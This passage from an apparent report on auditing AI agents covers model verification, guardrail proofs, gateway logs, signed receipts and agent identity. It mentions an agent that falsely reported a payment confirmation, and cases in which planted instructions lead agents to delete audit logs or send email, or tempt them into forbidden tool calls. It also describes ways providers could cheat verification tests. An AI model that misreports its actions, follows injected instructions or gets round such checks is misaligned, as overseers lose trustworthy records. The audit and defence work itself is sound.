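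The Singapore standard also warns that checking a control's design and confirming that it is in place do not show that it worked throughout the period. This is why the March claim is undecidable in State A. For events that leave nothing to observe, the ISCA gives the example of a telecommunications company, whose auditors typically cannot verify revenue from individual calls alone, so they test the controls that capture calls and pass them to the billing system. An auditor might similarly test the logging of agent actions that leave no outside trace, such as reading a file, by making the agent read known files and checking that each one appears in the log. This would be evidence that the logging works, but would not prove that it captured every file the agent read in March.

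Zhao leaves out several parts of a professional engagement, including the auditor's independence and materiality, which is whether an error is important enough to affect the decisions of the report's users. The IAASB describes an organisation that complied with nine provisions of a law and breached one. The practitioner has to judge whether it complied as a whole, partly by considering how significant the breached provision is. Under Zhao's rule, one email without a grant contradicts the March claim, whether the email contained a lunch menu or a client's trade secrets. An assurance practitioner could instead report that the firm complied except for that email, or reach an adverse conclusion if the breach was serious and pervasive enough.

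Zhao's strict rule suits a claim that contains the word "every". If a firm wants to allow occasional errors, it can claim that at least 99% of the emails had a grant. One exception would no longer contradict the claim, and the auditor would need a reliable total to calculate the percentage.

Assurance work also allows a wider range of outcomes when evidence is missing. If practitioners cannot get enough evidence, ISAE 3000 requires them to qualify their conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law allows it. They can first try other procedures, such as looking for a backup of the server log lost in State D. The IAASB also accepts that evidence is usually "persuasive rather than conclusive". Zhao's "supported" is more demanding because it requires evidence that no action in scope escaped the records.

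The method also omits sampling. The FRC, which sets UK auditing standards, defines audit sampling as testing less than 100% of a population while giving every unit a chance of selection. The auditor then draws a conclusion about the whole population and accepts some risk that it is wrong. For a claim about every email, that risk can be large. If 1% of a large number of emails had no grant, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them about 55% of the time.

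For a rule like P-7, an auditor may not need a sample, since a program can compare every delivery with the grant log. The ISCA already describes automated tools that analyse entire populations of transactions. An auditor is more likely to need a sample when a person has to read each item, for example to judge whether thousands of attachments disclosed confidential information.

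## What can be checked about the model's part in an action?

An operator that claims to run the agent it documented is also claiming that a particular model answered the agent's requests. It usually cannot confirm this itself, because the model runs on the provider's machines and only text comes back. Suppose the firm in the email case says that a certain model proposed the email of 6 March, with the provider's safety filter switched on. To check this, an auditor would want five items from the inference boundary, and no single party holds them all:

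| Item | What the operator holds | What the provider holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The name that the harness requested | The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that produced the reply, and their precision |
| Full input | The text and tool descriptions that the harness sent | Any instructions that the provider added |
| Settings | Those that the harness chose, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is | The defaults for everything else, and often the random seed |
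| Reply | The text and tool calls that the harness received | The same, plus any hidden reasoning |
| Filters and monitors | Those in the operator's own software | Those on the provider's servers, with their versions and verdicts |

The request and the reply each exist in two copies, which an auditor can compare if the provider kept its copy. The provider is the only source for much of the other information about the model's part in an action.

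The provider may not be the company that trained the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and many companies sell access to the same one. Aggregators such as OpenRouter pass requests to dozens of these companies, so the firm's contract might be with the aggregator while another company runs the model.

### Which safeguards were active?

The safeguards around a model can depend on how a request reaches it. Just before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, as were about one in three of those from Anthropic's Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before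 Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, Anthropic replied that part of the test had used an API, the interface for developers' software, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's responses through both the API and the website and found them comparable.

Comparable answers suggest that any missing safeguards made little difference to this test, but only a record of the filters and instructions in force for each answer would show which safeguards were on.

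Some safeguards are outside the model. In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic says that its deployed models run with additional monitoring and Anthropic's own system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice. An agent's harness normally calls the model through the API and supplies the operator's system prompt instead. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a safeguard described for a chat product also applied to an agent built on the same model.

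A filter that lets everything through may leave no trace in the harness log. If a month's log contains no refusals, the filter may have found nothing to refuse, or it may have been off. To tell which, the auditor needs a record of each screening, with the filter's version and verdict.

### Why the model's name is not enough

Providers often save money by quantizing a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. This may change how the model behaves. Providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies serving the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference copy in their tool-calling behaviour. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

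An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can log a hash of the file it loaded. Tracing that file back to the original model is harder. Developers can sign the full-precision weights, but many people run a quantized copy that somebody else made. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of such copies. None included enough information for a third party to recreate a file exactly, partly because the file format has no field for the software environment that produced the file.

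However, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit from four collections that disclosed most of their inputs, after supplying the missing details, such as a compiler setting. If publishers recorded these details, an auditor could check whether the quantized model that an agent used came from the signed one.

### Replaying a reply with the same seed

When the model runs on a provider's machines, the auditor needs evidence from its outputs. The most direct approach is to give a trusted copy of the model the same input and compare the outputs. Models produce text in short pieces called tokens, and normally choose each one partly at random. These choices depend on a starting number called the seed, so a copy that uses the same seed should make nearly the same choices.

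Token-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, works as follows:

1. The provider generates a reply with a seed that the verifier knows.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished reply into a trusted copy of the model. In a single pass, the copy computes a score for every possible token at every position. This is faster than generating the reply again.
3. For each possible token, the verifier recreates the random noise from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the score. The token with the highest total is the one that the trusted copy would have chosen.
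4. The verifier subtracts the total of the provider's token from the highest total. The difference is zero if the two tokens are the same, and large if the trusted copy would have been very unlikely to choose the provider's token. A cap prevents a few extreme differences from dominating.
5. The verifier averages the differences over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs on different hardware.

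The threshold is necessary because machines round differently, so honest runs do not match perfectly. In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection with the AUC, which describes how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Compression of only the model's working memory to 8 bits was harder to detect, typically requiring 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one of the three models, when the provider's hardware could differ from the verifier's, the standard score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

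An agent's tool call may be only a few dozen tokens long. A slightly misconfigured model often produces over 95% of the same tokens as the correct one, so a short reply contains little evidence of which one produced it. Token-DiFR is therefore better suited to checking all the replies in March than the single reply that proposed the email of 6 March. If the provider had sent only that request to a cheaper model, an average over the month could easily miss it.

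The verifier needs the model's weights, so a customer cannot use Token-DiFR to check a closed model such as Claude or GPT. The provider could run the check itself or give an auditor access. Someone must also have recorded the seed when the model ran. At temperature zero the verifier needs no seed, because the model always takes the highest-scoring token, but a dishonest provider could run the correct model only for those requests.

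Without a seed, the verifier can still use the trusted copy to measure how unlikely the reply's tokens are on average. Karvonen and colleagues found that this method can need five to ten times as much text to detect problems such as quantization, and that a provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

A mismatch also does not prove that the provider used a different model. If the provider added instructions to the prompt that the operator's log omits, the trusted copy will compute different scores, and a reply from the claimed model may fail the check. The auditor would have to rule this out before accusing the provider of substituting another model.

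### Fingerprints from inside the model

A provider can supply stronger evidence by saving some of the model's internal numbers, called activations, along with the reply. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed in 2025, records the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer and their positions. The verifier runs the reply through a trusted copy of the model and compares the activations. Activation-DiFR, an alternative from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations with a random projection that the provider and the verifier share. It detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and needed 25 to 75% less data than existing methods.

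Two tokens is short enough for a single tool call. However, a matching fingerprint does not prove that the model wrote the text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that a provider could write any text it liked, run it through the correct model afterwards and save the resulting activations, and the fingerprint would pass the check. This would save no money, because the provider would still have to run the correct model. A matching fingerprint is therefore good evidence that the provider did not cut costs by running a different model, but much weaker evidence in a dispute over whether somebody invented the tool call that proposed the email.

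### Can a replay be exact?

An exact replay would avoid thresholds and averages, but rounding can make outputs vary between runs. In a study that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers even without deliberate randomness. The rounding depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers, which varies with batch size, hardware and software.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of this variation is predictable. In tests on standard inference software, results were identical to the last bit when the following stayed the same:

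- the type of graphics processor
- the software versions
- the quantization format and the low-level routines that handle it
- the way the model was split across processors
- the number of requests in the batch

Only the batch size normally changes while the system runs, so the provider would have to record one extra number for each pass through the model. The content of the other requests in the batch did not affect the results. The one exception was some quantized models, whose results varied between runs because they used a routine that adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

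The verifier does not need the same processors that ran the model. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates several types of Nvidia graphics processor on an ordinary processor, and it reproduced a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter model bit for bit.

If a provider kept these details and the seed, an auditor with the weights could get a yes-or-no answer about a single tool call, which Token-DiFR cannot give. Large providers have not yet shown that they can do this for everyday traffic. Alternatively, a provider could make only the important requests repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens at normal speed, then recomputes them in batches of a fixed shape. It releases the tokens only if the two results match, and otherwise goes back. Its intended uses include auditing, so an operator might request this mode whenever an agent can send email or make payments.

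### Proofs that keep the weights secret

All of these replays require the weights, which companies with closed models do not want to share. A zero-knowledge proof could solve this problem, because it shows cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data behind it. The provider would first publish a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without disclosing them, and then prove that a reply came from those weights.

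Proving a model's computation is still prohibitively slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite two systems, one of which took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. The other took 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove each pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At the second system's rate, a reply of 2,000 tokens would need about 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving. These figures date from 2024 and 2025 and come from models that are small by current standards.

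*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the burden by having the provider prove only the replies that an auditor selects. The provider commits to the full-precision model and, while running a version that takes less compute, also commits to the scores behind each choice of token. For a selected reply, it proves how far those scores were from the ones the full-precision model would have produced. The auditor can decide how large a difference to accept. The provider has to set up the scheme in advance, because it cannot commit to the scores for past replies after a complaint arrives.

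A commitment also does not identify the model by name, so an auditor would still need evidence that the committed weights are those of the model in the firm's documentation.

### Tests that need no cooperation

An operator can test the endpoint, the address that receives its requests, without its provider's help. One way is to ask for random answers. Language models are poor at choosing at random, and each model returns some answers more often than others in its own pattern.

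*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) fingerprinted 165 models using their one-word answers to prompts in four languages. The prompts asked for things like a random number between 1 and 100, a colour or a city. To check an endpoint, auditors compare its answers with those from a deployment they trust. Any threshold for a match produces some false alarms and some missed substitutions. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, both were 7.3% with all 40 combinations of task and language, and 10.6% with only eight combinations, or about 120 queries. The study cost less than $35.

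Bruckner had to exclude models whose hidden reasoning cannot be turned off, because their answers do not come directly from a single pass. This is a serious gap for agents that use such models. But the study found that one endpoint, which a company sold as its own flagship model, was indistinguishable from the open-weight model Qwen.

A dishonest provider may substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. IRIS, a test from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026), is designed to detect this also. The auditor prompts the endpoint for short random strings, and IRIS measures 179 features of each, such as how often a symbol repeats. A classifier trained by the auditor on answers from known models then estimates which model wrote each string. Before querying the suspect endpoint, IRIS calculates how many queries it needs. Within the Qwen3 family, it distinguished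 models with an AUC of 0.99. When 30% of requests went to another model, IRIS detected this 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. That result covers only pairs of models whose answers differed enough for the test to work.

IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that advertised the same model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to real differences in quantization and low-level software. A flag therefore does not necessarily mean that a provider swapped the model. The operator's contract also may not specify how much quantization is acceptable.

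TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for such legitimate differences. The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model, but only text from the endpoint. The test first scores how unlikely each response is under the claimed model, compared with that model's typical output. It then finds the temperature at which the batch's scores balance out around zero, which removes much of the effect of the provider's settings. Finally, it counts the responses that still score as very unlikely and compares the count with a threshold set from runs of the genuine model under 16 to 19 configurations.

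On 26 endpoints classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. The researchers then simulated providers that sent 10% of requests to a substitute, in 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and request type. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the combinations. In one combination, an earlier Qwen release running on its developer's own platform replaced the current one, and the test never detected it, even with 400 requests. Operators may care about this kind of substitution because an older version can behave differently while its text looks much the same.

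A dishonest provider could also cheat the test by recognising known test questions and sending only those to the genuine model. Bruckner's remedy is to vary the wording, which is easy with everyday questions. Zhang and colleagues cite work showing that training can make a weaker model imitate another model's fingerprint.

A bigger problem for after-the-fact audits is that these tests use new requests. A test in April cannot establish which model ran on 6 March. The operator could run a test every week and keep the dated results, which would at least show whether the endpoint changed around the time of the email. The scoring in *API-TAIL* needs only prompts and responses, so an auditor might be able to apply it to an agent's stored replies. However, its tests used chat, code and mathematics prompts rather than agent runs, and the verdict would still cover a batch of replies rather than a single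 one.

### Proving that a filter ran

Even if the auditor can confirm which model ran, the firm's claim about the safety filter still has to be checked. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for proving that a particular filter, or guardrail, ran before a response went out. The developer puts a public program containing the guardrail into a trusted execution environment, then loads the private agent into it. All the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the public program. The hardware platform signs a statement containing a hash of that program and a hash of the user's input and the response. Anyone can check the signature, calculate the two hashes and compare them with those in the statement, without seeing the agent's private instructions.

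In simulated attacks, the check caught every change to the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the response. Running the agent this way added 34% to response times on average, and each signed statement took about a tenth of a second. The server cost only about 19 cents an hour, but that was 18.5 times as much as a basic one that could run the same agent.

Such a statement gives an auditor much better evidence than an entry in the operator's log recording that the filter was on. It shows which version of the public program ran and ties it to a particular response. It does not show that the filter made the right decision. One of the guardrails in the experiments, Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of the unsafe messages in the test data. Because the guardrail must be public, a dishonest developer can also study it to find ways around it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise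 the proof as a proof of safety.

The proof can also depend on services outside the protected hardware. In the experiments, Llama Guard and the agent's main model, GPT-5.1, both ran on outside servers. The signed statement could show that the program called these services, but not which weights produced the responses, so the auditor would again need one of the model checks described above. The two hashes also do not cover the tool calls the agent made between the user's input and the final response. An auditor would have to read the public program to learn whether those calls passed through the guardrail, and would need another record to see what they contained.

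### From the reply to the email

Even if the provider could prove that the documented model, with its filter on, produced the tool call for the email of 6 March, the firm might not have sent the email the model proposed. A gate could have blocked the call, or the harness could have changed the recipient before passing the call on. To find out, the auditor has to compare the proposed call with the mail gateway's record of what it delivered.

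The proof would not explain why the model proposed the email either. The user may have asked for it, or one of the papers in the folder may have contained a hidden instruction to send it. An exact replay would produce the same tool call in both cases. If the auditor found such an instruction in the stored input, they could remove it and replay the request to see whether the model still proposed the email. The result would be evidence of the instruction's effect, but the auditor would still have to find out who put the instruction in the folder.

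## What evidence do tool calls leave?

What happens to a proposed call depends on the software between the model and the tool, so an auditor needs a record from that software. A gateway is often the best place to make this record, because it handles both the call the agent proposed and the call the tool received.

### One call through a gateway

Suppose the firm in the email case had put a gateway between its document agent and the email tool. A call would go through five steps, and the auditor would want certain fields from each:

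| Step | Fields the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Agent, tool and tool version, exact arguments, time, operation identifier |
| Policy check | Policy version and the result of each rule |
| Decision | Allow, block or hold, and whether the decision took effect. For a held call, who reviewed it and when |
| Execution | Whether the call ran, and the arguments that the tool received |
| Result | What the tool returned, what the model received, and any reference number from the affected system |

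The operation identifier labels a single call and serves the same purpose as the correlation identifier missing from the log entry for tx-31. The tool's version matters because its name and description may not reveal everything it does. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a description can omit capabilities and side effects.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes Oathpost, a product whose client library sends each proposed call to a decision service before running the tool. The service records the result of every rule. When part of the system is down, Oathpost can skip some rules it can't evaluate and still allow the call, if the agent has less strict settings. It marks those rules "not evaluated" instead of passed, a difference that a log containing only "allow" would not show.

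Oathpost also has an observation mode, in which a call that the policy would deny runs anyway. The record then has one field for the policy's verdict, "deny", and another for the decision that took effect, "allow". An auditor who had only the first field would wrongly conclude that the call never ran.

Even an effective "allow" does not prove that the call ran. Shaw sent 155,946 requests to the service in 70 runs, most of which included a deliberate fault such as a database crash. The log contained decisions for 287 requests that never received an answer. Another 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request, when the client library would already have timed out. Under the strict setting, the library blocks a call if no answer arrives in time, so the log could show permission for an email that the agent never sent.

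Under Oathpost's default setting, if the library cannot get a decision on a call, it runs the call anyway and notes this in a separate file on the agent's side. An auditor needs both that file and the main log, and has to compare them before counting calls. In another of Shaw's tests, 65 calls appeared as unchecked in the separate file and as checked in the main log.

Oathpost saves each decision to disk before it answers, and Shaw found no delivered decision without a record. For comparison, Shaw let the database confirm new entries before they were on disk, then crashed it. Each of five runs lost the record of at least one delivered decision, and seven records were lost in total. Every log still passed its integrity check, because only the newest entries were missing.

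If a gateway can change a tool's result before the agent receives it, the record needs both the original and the version the agent received. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a gateway that checks tool responses against content policies before passing them to the agent. If such a gateway removed a passage, the tool's output alone would not show what the model had read before its next decision. A tool's result can also differ from its actual effect, so an auditor checking an email the agent sent would also want the mail system's own message number to find the delivery record.

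### A harmful call in a harmless-looking log

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a tool call that only its arguments reveal as harmful. A user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, but somebody has planted an instruction in the feedback. The model then proposes a database query that reads the table of users and then deletes a table called "audit_log".

Suppose an agent makes a database call that reads one table and then deletes another, which holds audit records. A log that kept only the tool's name, the time and the status would record a successful query, just as it would for an ordinary query about customer reviews. If the log also kept the beginning of each argument, the auditor might see the command that reads the first table but not the one that deletes the second. Only the full text of the call shows what the agent did. The log should also be stored where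 the tool cannot reach it, since a call like this one could delete it.

Some systems log a hash of the arguments to save space or protect private data. An auditor who has a copy of the query from another source can use the hash to confirm that the copy is exact. Without a copy, the auditor can't learn anything about the deletion from the hash.

### Rules in the prompt and rules outside the model

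An operator can write a rule into the model's prompt, for instance that the agent may email only one outside lawyer. The stored prompt shows only that the model received the rule, not that any software would have enforced it. The same is true of the project rules that coding agents read.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, support this point with rates of unauthorised tool calls from *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026). In that study, three models each received 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using a forbidden tool. In one task, a user of an analytics agent claimed to be the chief financial officer and demanded a $5,000 refund, which required a payment tool outside the agent's permissions. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool under three conditions:

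| Model | No instruction | List of permitted tools in the prompt | Forbidden tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Lee and Lee wrongly report 48.5 to 68.5% as the range for control by prompt alone, as does Uppala in the abstract. Those rates come from models that had received no instruction about which tools to use. With a rule in the prompt, the range was 4.0 to 37.0%.

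Even the lower range probably overstates the problem for ordinary use. The tasks were adversarial, two of the models were small, and all three are now old. The test also forced each model to pick a tool, so a model could not refuse by calling none. In a separate test without this constraint, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99% of the requests that its permitted tools could not satisfy.

The last column is 0% by design, so it doesn't measure how well the models behave. A gateway removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it, and checked each call again before execution in case a model named a tool that was not on its list. Uppala notes that this design does not protect against a stolen signing key or a tampered list of tools.

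If a rule is only in the prompt, the auditor has to examine every call, because a model that usually obeys may have disobeyed on any one of them. If a gateway enforces the rule, the auditor can instead check that the rule was in force throughout the audit period and that calls had no other route to the tool. The gateway's configuration and decision log are evidence that the rule was in force.

An enforced rule can still be too narrow. Lee and Lee tested a rule that certain protected fields must not reach the model. When the rule was only in the prompt, the fields reached the model in all 105 cases. A gateway that removed the fields from the tool's output reduced this to zero. But the gateway let sensitive values through in all seven cases where they appeared outside the named fields, for example in a free-text note. Its log could then correctly show that it had removed every protected field,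 even though the model had still received the sensitive information.

### What the Aegis tests measured

Aegis, the gate from the earlier example, has published test results. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, including text in nested structures, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks. It then blocks calls that violate the operator's policies and holds high-risk ones for review. While a call is on hold, the agent stops completely, and the reviewer sees the tool's name, the full arguments and the reasons for the warning. The log includes details of the review.

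Yuan and colleagues tested Aegis in three ways:

- **Attacks:** it blocked all 48 in a set that the researchers had put together.
- **Harmless calls:** it wrongly flagged 6 of 500, or 1.2%. All six were legitimate database queries with an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack.
- **Delay:** the median of 8.3 milliseconds comes from 1,000 calls, and the delay was 23.1 milliseconds or less in 99% of them. This does not include the time a person takes to review a held call, which can be up to five minutes.

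The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence than it sounds. A gateway that misses 6% of attacks would still block every attack in a random sample of 48 about one time in twenty. Yuan and colleagues chose their 48 from published techniques rather than at random, and most belong to categories for which Aegis has patterns. They acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants.

The set also provides little evidence about cases like the email of 6 March. Only two of the 48 attacks tried to send data out, and no category covered leaks of personal information. The only pattern for outgoing data matches a payload together with an external web address, which an email to a press office need not contain.

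A test that scores each tool call separately cannot show how well a gateway detects an attack spread over several harmless-looking calls. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a gateway with detectors for seven multi-step attacks, but acknowledges that its per-call tests could not measure how much these detectors helped.

Aegis intercepts calls by modifying the software libraries that the agent uses, so it misses any call the agent makes another way. The tests covered blocking but not whether an outsider could reconstruct each call from the Aegis log and reach the right verdict.

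### Security findings in open-source agents

Nian and colleagues use a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects as evidence that most agents are not ready for auditing. The scanner, Agent Audit, examines source code and configuration files without running the agent. It produced 617 findings and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without validating it.

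These are possible security weaknesses, and the scan did not measure auditability. A project's weaknesses don't show how fully it records calls, and a project that validates every input could still keep no log. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the findings are only a proxy for auditability, but they argue that the two are connected because an insecure system cannot produce trustworthy records. For example, an attacker who can run commands through a tool might also be able to edit the log.

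It is also unclear how many of the 617 findings are real weaknesses, since only 134 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of OpenClaw with a later version of the scanner, automatic triage classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. Most of these came from the wide privileges that OpenClaw gives its extensions by design. Some of the same researchers built both Agent Audit and Aegis, so evidence from an independent team would be stronger. The scanner may be most useful before deployment, when an operator can still fix the code. *Agent Audit* (2026) presents it as a complement to filters that check live requests.

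### Who signs the receipt?

A receipt is a signed statement that a particular action took place. How much it proves depends on who holds the signing key, and there are three main candidates:

| Signer | Example | Who could forge a receipt | What leaves no receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's runtime | NabaOS | The operator, or anyone else with the secret key | Calls made outside the runtime |
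| The operator's gateway | Aegis | The operator | Calls that bypass the gateway |
| The service that received the call | Sello | The service | Calls that never reached a participating service |

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system in which the runtime, the part of the harness that executes tool calls, signs a receipt for every call. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, some extracted facts and the time. NabaOS then checks the agent's message to the user against the receipts. If the agent reports five emails and the receipt shows three, NabaOS warns the user.

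In tests on 1,800 artificial scenarios, NabaOS detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 91% of all planted errors. It wrongly flagged 4% of correct responses. So it could have caught agents like the one that reported a payment confirmation no tool had returned.

The model can't forge receipts from the runtime because it never has the key, but the operator can. NabaOS uses the same secret key to sign receipts and to check them. An outside auditor would therefore need a copy of the key, and anyone with the key can also produce a valid receipt for an invented call. In Basu's format, the signature also doesn't cover the number of results or the extracted facts, so the auditor would need the stored output to verify those.

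A gateway can run separately from the agent, so a faulty or compromised agent cannot easily rewrite the gateway's receipts. Aegis uses a key pair, which lets an auditor check a signature without being able to forge one. The gateway's record also includes the calls it blocked, which never reach the service. But the operator normally controls the gateway and its keys, so records from a gateway run by an independent company would be better evidence. In May 2026, this was still only a plan at Pipelock, one of the projects surveyed in *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026).

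### How Sello works

Figuera's own protocol, Sello, gives the signing job to the service that receives the call. It distinguishes between the agent's owner, on whose behalf the agent acts, and the operator, which may be another company that hosts it. One call goes as follows:

1. The agent calls a service and presents an authorization token, a signed file stating what it may do. The token also contains the owner's public encryption key.
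2. The service checks the signature on the token. Because the signature covers the owner's key, nobody can replace that key without the service noticing.
3. The service carries out the action or refuses it.
4. The service writes a receipt containing the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the status and the time.
5. The service encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, then signs it with its own private key.
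6. The service submits the receipt to a public log that only accepts additions. The log returns a proof that it contains the receipt.
7. Later, the owner searches the log for the token's hash. The owner checks each receipt's proof of inclusion and signature, then decrypts it.

Figuera sums up the design in four properties. The receiving service signs the receipt. Only the owner can read its contents. The receipt is in a public log, and independent witnesses countersign the log's state. The owner can find the receipts without relying on the agent or its operator. Figuera found no other system with all four, although some have part of the design. In Signet, for example, the tool server can sign its responses with its own key.

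On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds of the service's computing time, and checking one took the owner 0.28 milliseconds. Each signed receipt was 467 bytes, whatever the size of the call. An owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. These figures come from a simulated log on the same machine and exclude the time needed to send a receipt to a real log.

Figuera recommends sending receipts in the background so that the agent does not have to wait. But if the service crashed after completing the action and before submitting the receipt, the action could go unrecorded. Oathpost avoids this for its decisions by saving each one before answering, though on Shaw's laptop one customer's log could sustain only about 58 decisions per second.

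Sello's standard receipt shows that an agent made a call and includes a hash of the arguments, but not the arguments themselves. If an outside mail service issued one for the email of 6 March, the auditor could hash the arguments in the firm's log and compare the two hashes. A match would confirm the recipient and the attachment. If the firm had lost its log, the receipt would not show where the email went unless the service had added that in an optional field.

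### The limits of receipts from services

Few services have a reason to join. They would have to change their software and manage signing keys, mainly to benefit other companies' customers. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and suggests three things that might change this: a legal requirement, payment systems that settle only transactions with receipts, and customers willing to pay more for services that issue them.

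A service can also sign a false receipt, for instance if it colludes with the operator. Sello cannot detect this from one receipt. An auditor may become suspicious if other services that should have been involved have no record of the action. For example, a receipt for a hotel booking would be doubtful if the payment company also used Sello but had no matching receipt.

Many actions reach no participating service. An agent may read a local file, run code on its own machine or send mail through a service that has not joined. An owner who finds no receipts therefore cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or acted only in these ways. Figuera proposes that selected services send the owner regular signals, so that a missing signal would reveal interference. Nobody has built this, and an operator might be able to block the signals.

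Sello is also less useful when the owner is the one being audited. In the email case, the firm both owns and runs the agent, so only the firm could decrypt the receipts, and a client would depend on it to disclose them all. If the client had the token's hash, it could at least count the matching entries in the public log and ask about any that the firm had left out. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt for a regulator as well as the owner, but has not implemented this. A client who distrusts the firm would need a receipt from an outside mail provider rather than from the firm's own mail gateway.

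## Who authorised the agent, and which agent acted?

Records of tool calls usually name an account, but several people and programs may share it. In the email case, the mail gateway recorded a fourth email from the agent's account, and the account name alone could not show whether the agent or a person had sent it.

Few organisations give their agents separate accounts. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. The others run them on shared API keys (45.6%) or people's credentials. An API key is a secret string that a program sends to a service to gain access, and the service cannot distinguish between programs that send the same key. If an agent uses an employee's login, the log names the employee even when the agent acted.

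Agents that start other agents make it harder to tell which agent acted. At a July 2026 meeting of the IETF, the internet standards body, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them. An outside service then attributes every request to the first agent.

Even if only one agent uses an account, it may be unclear what "agent" refers to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity, each of which leaves something open:

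| Identity | What it refers to | Typical evidence | What an auditor still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights | Hash of the weights | Which deployment used them |
| Agent | A configuration of instructions and tools | Hash of the system prompt | Which running copy acted |
| Workload | One running copy of the software | Short-lived certificate | On whose behalf it acted |
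| Delegated | Authority that a person or organisation passed on | Access token | What the holder did with it |

The agent's log in the email case records the sender as "doc-agent/2.4.1". If this is the name and version of a configuration, two copies running at the same time would share it.

### Identifiers and short-lived credentials

*Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should delegate authority to agents in a way that others can verify and audit. An earlier version of the proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), says a service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for the actions it requests. A shared API key does not establish either of the first two. The proposal extends existing web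 standards for login and permissions, which already let a calendar app read a user's appointments without the user's password.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to combine such standards. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS), which is still a work in progress. Most speakers at the July meeting supported the project, though one thought the draft conflated its definitions.

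Kasselman and colleagues give each agent exactly one identifier, which must not change while that identity exists. The agent proves it owns the identifier with a credential tied to a cryptographic key. In the stronger variants, the agent's software signs each request with the private key, so a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it. Every credential must have an expiry time and should be short-lived. The language model must never have access to a credential, because a hidden instruction in a document could cause the model to disclose it.

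A platform may host many agents for the same customer. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) proposes that the platform give each agent an identifier that it never reassigns. An auditor could then look up an entry from March knowing that the identifier had not since been given to another agent.

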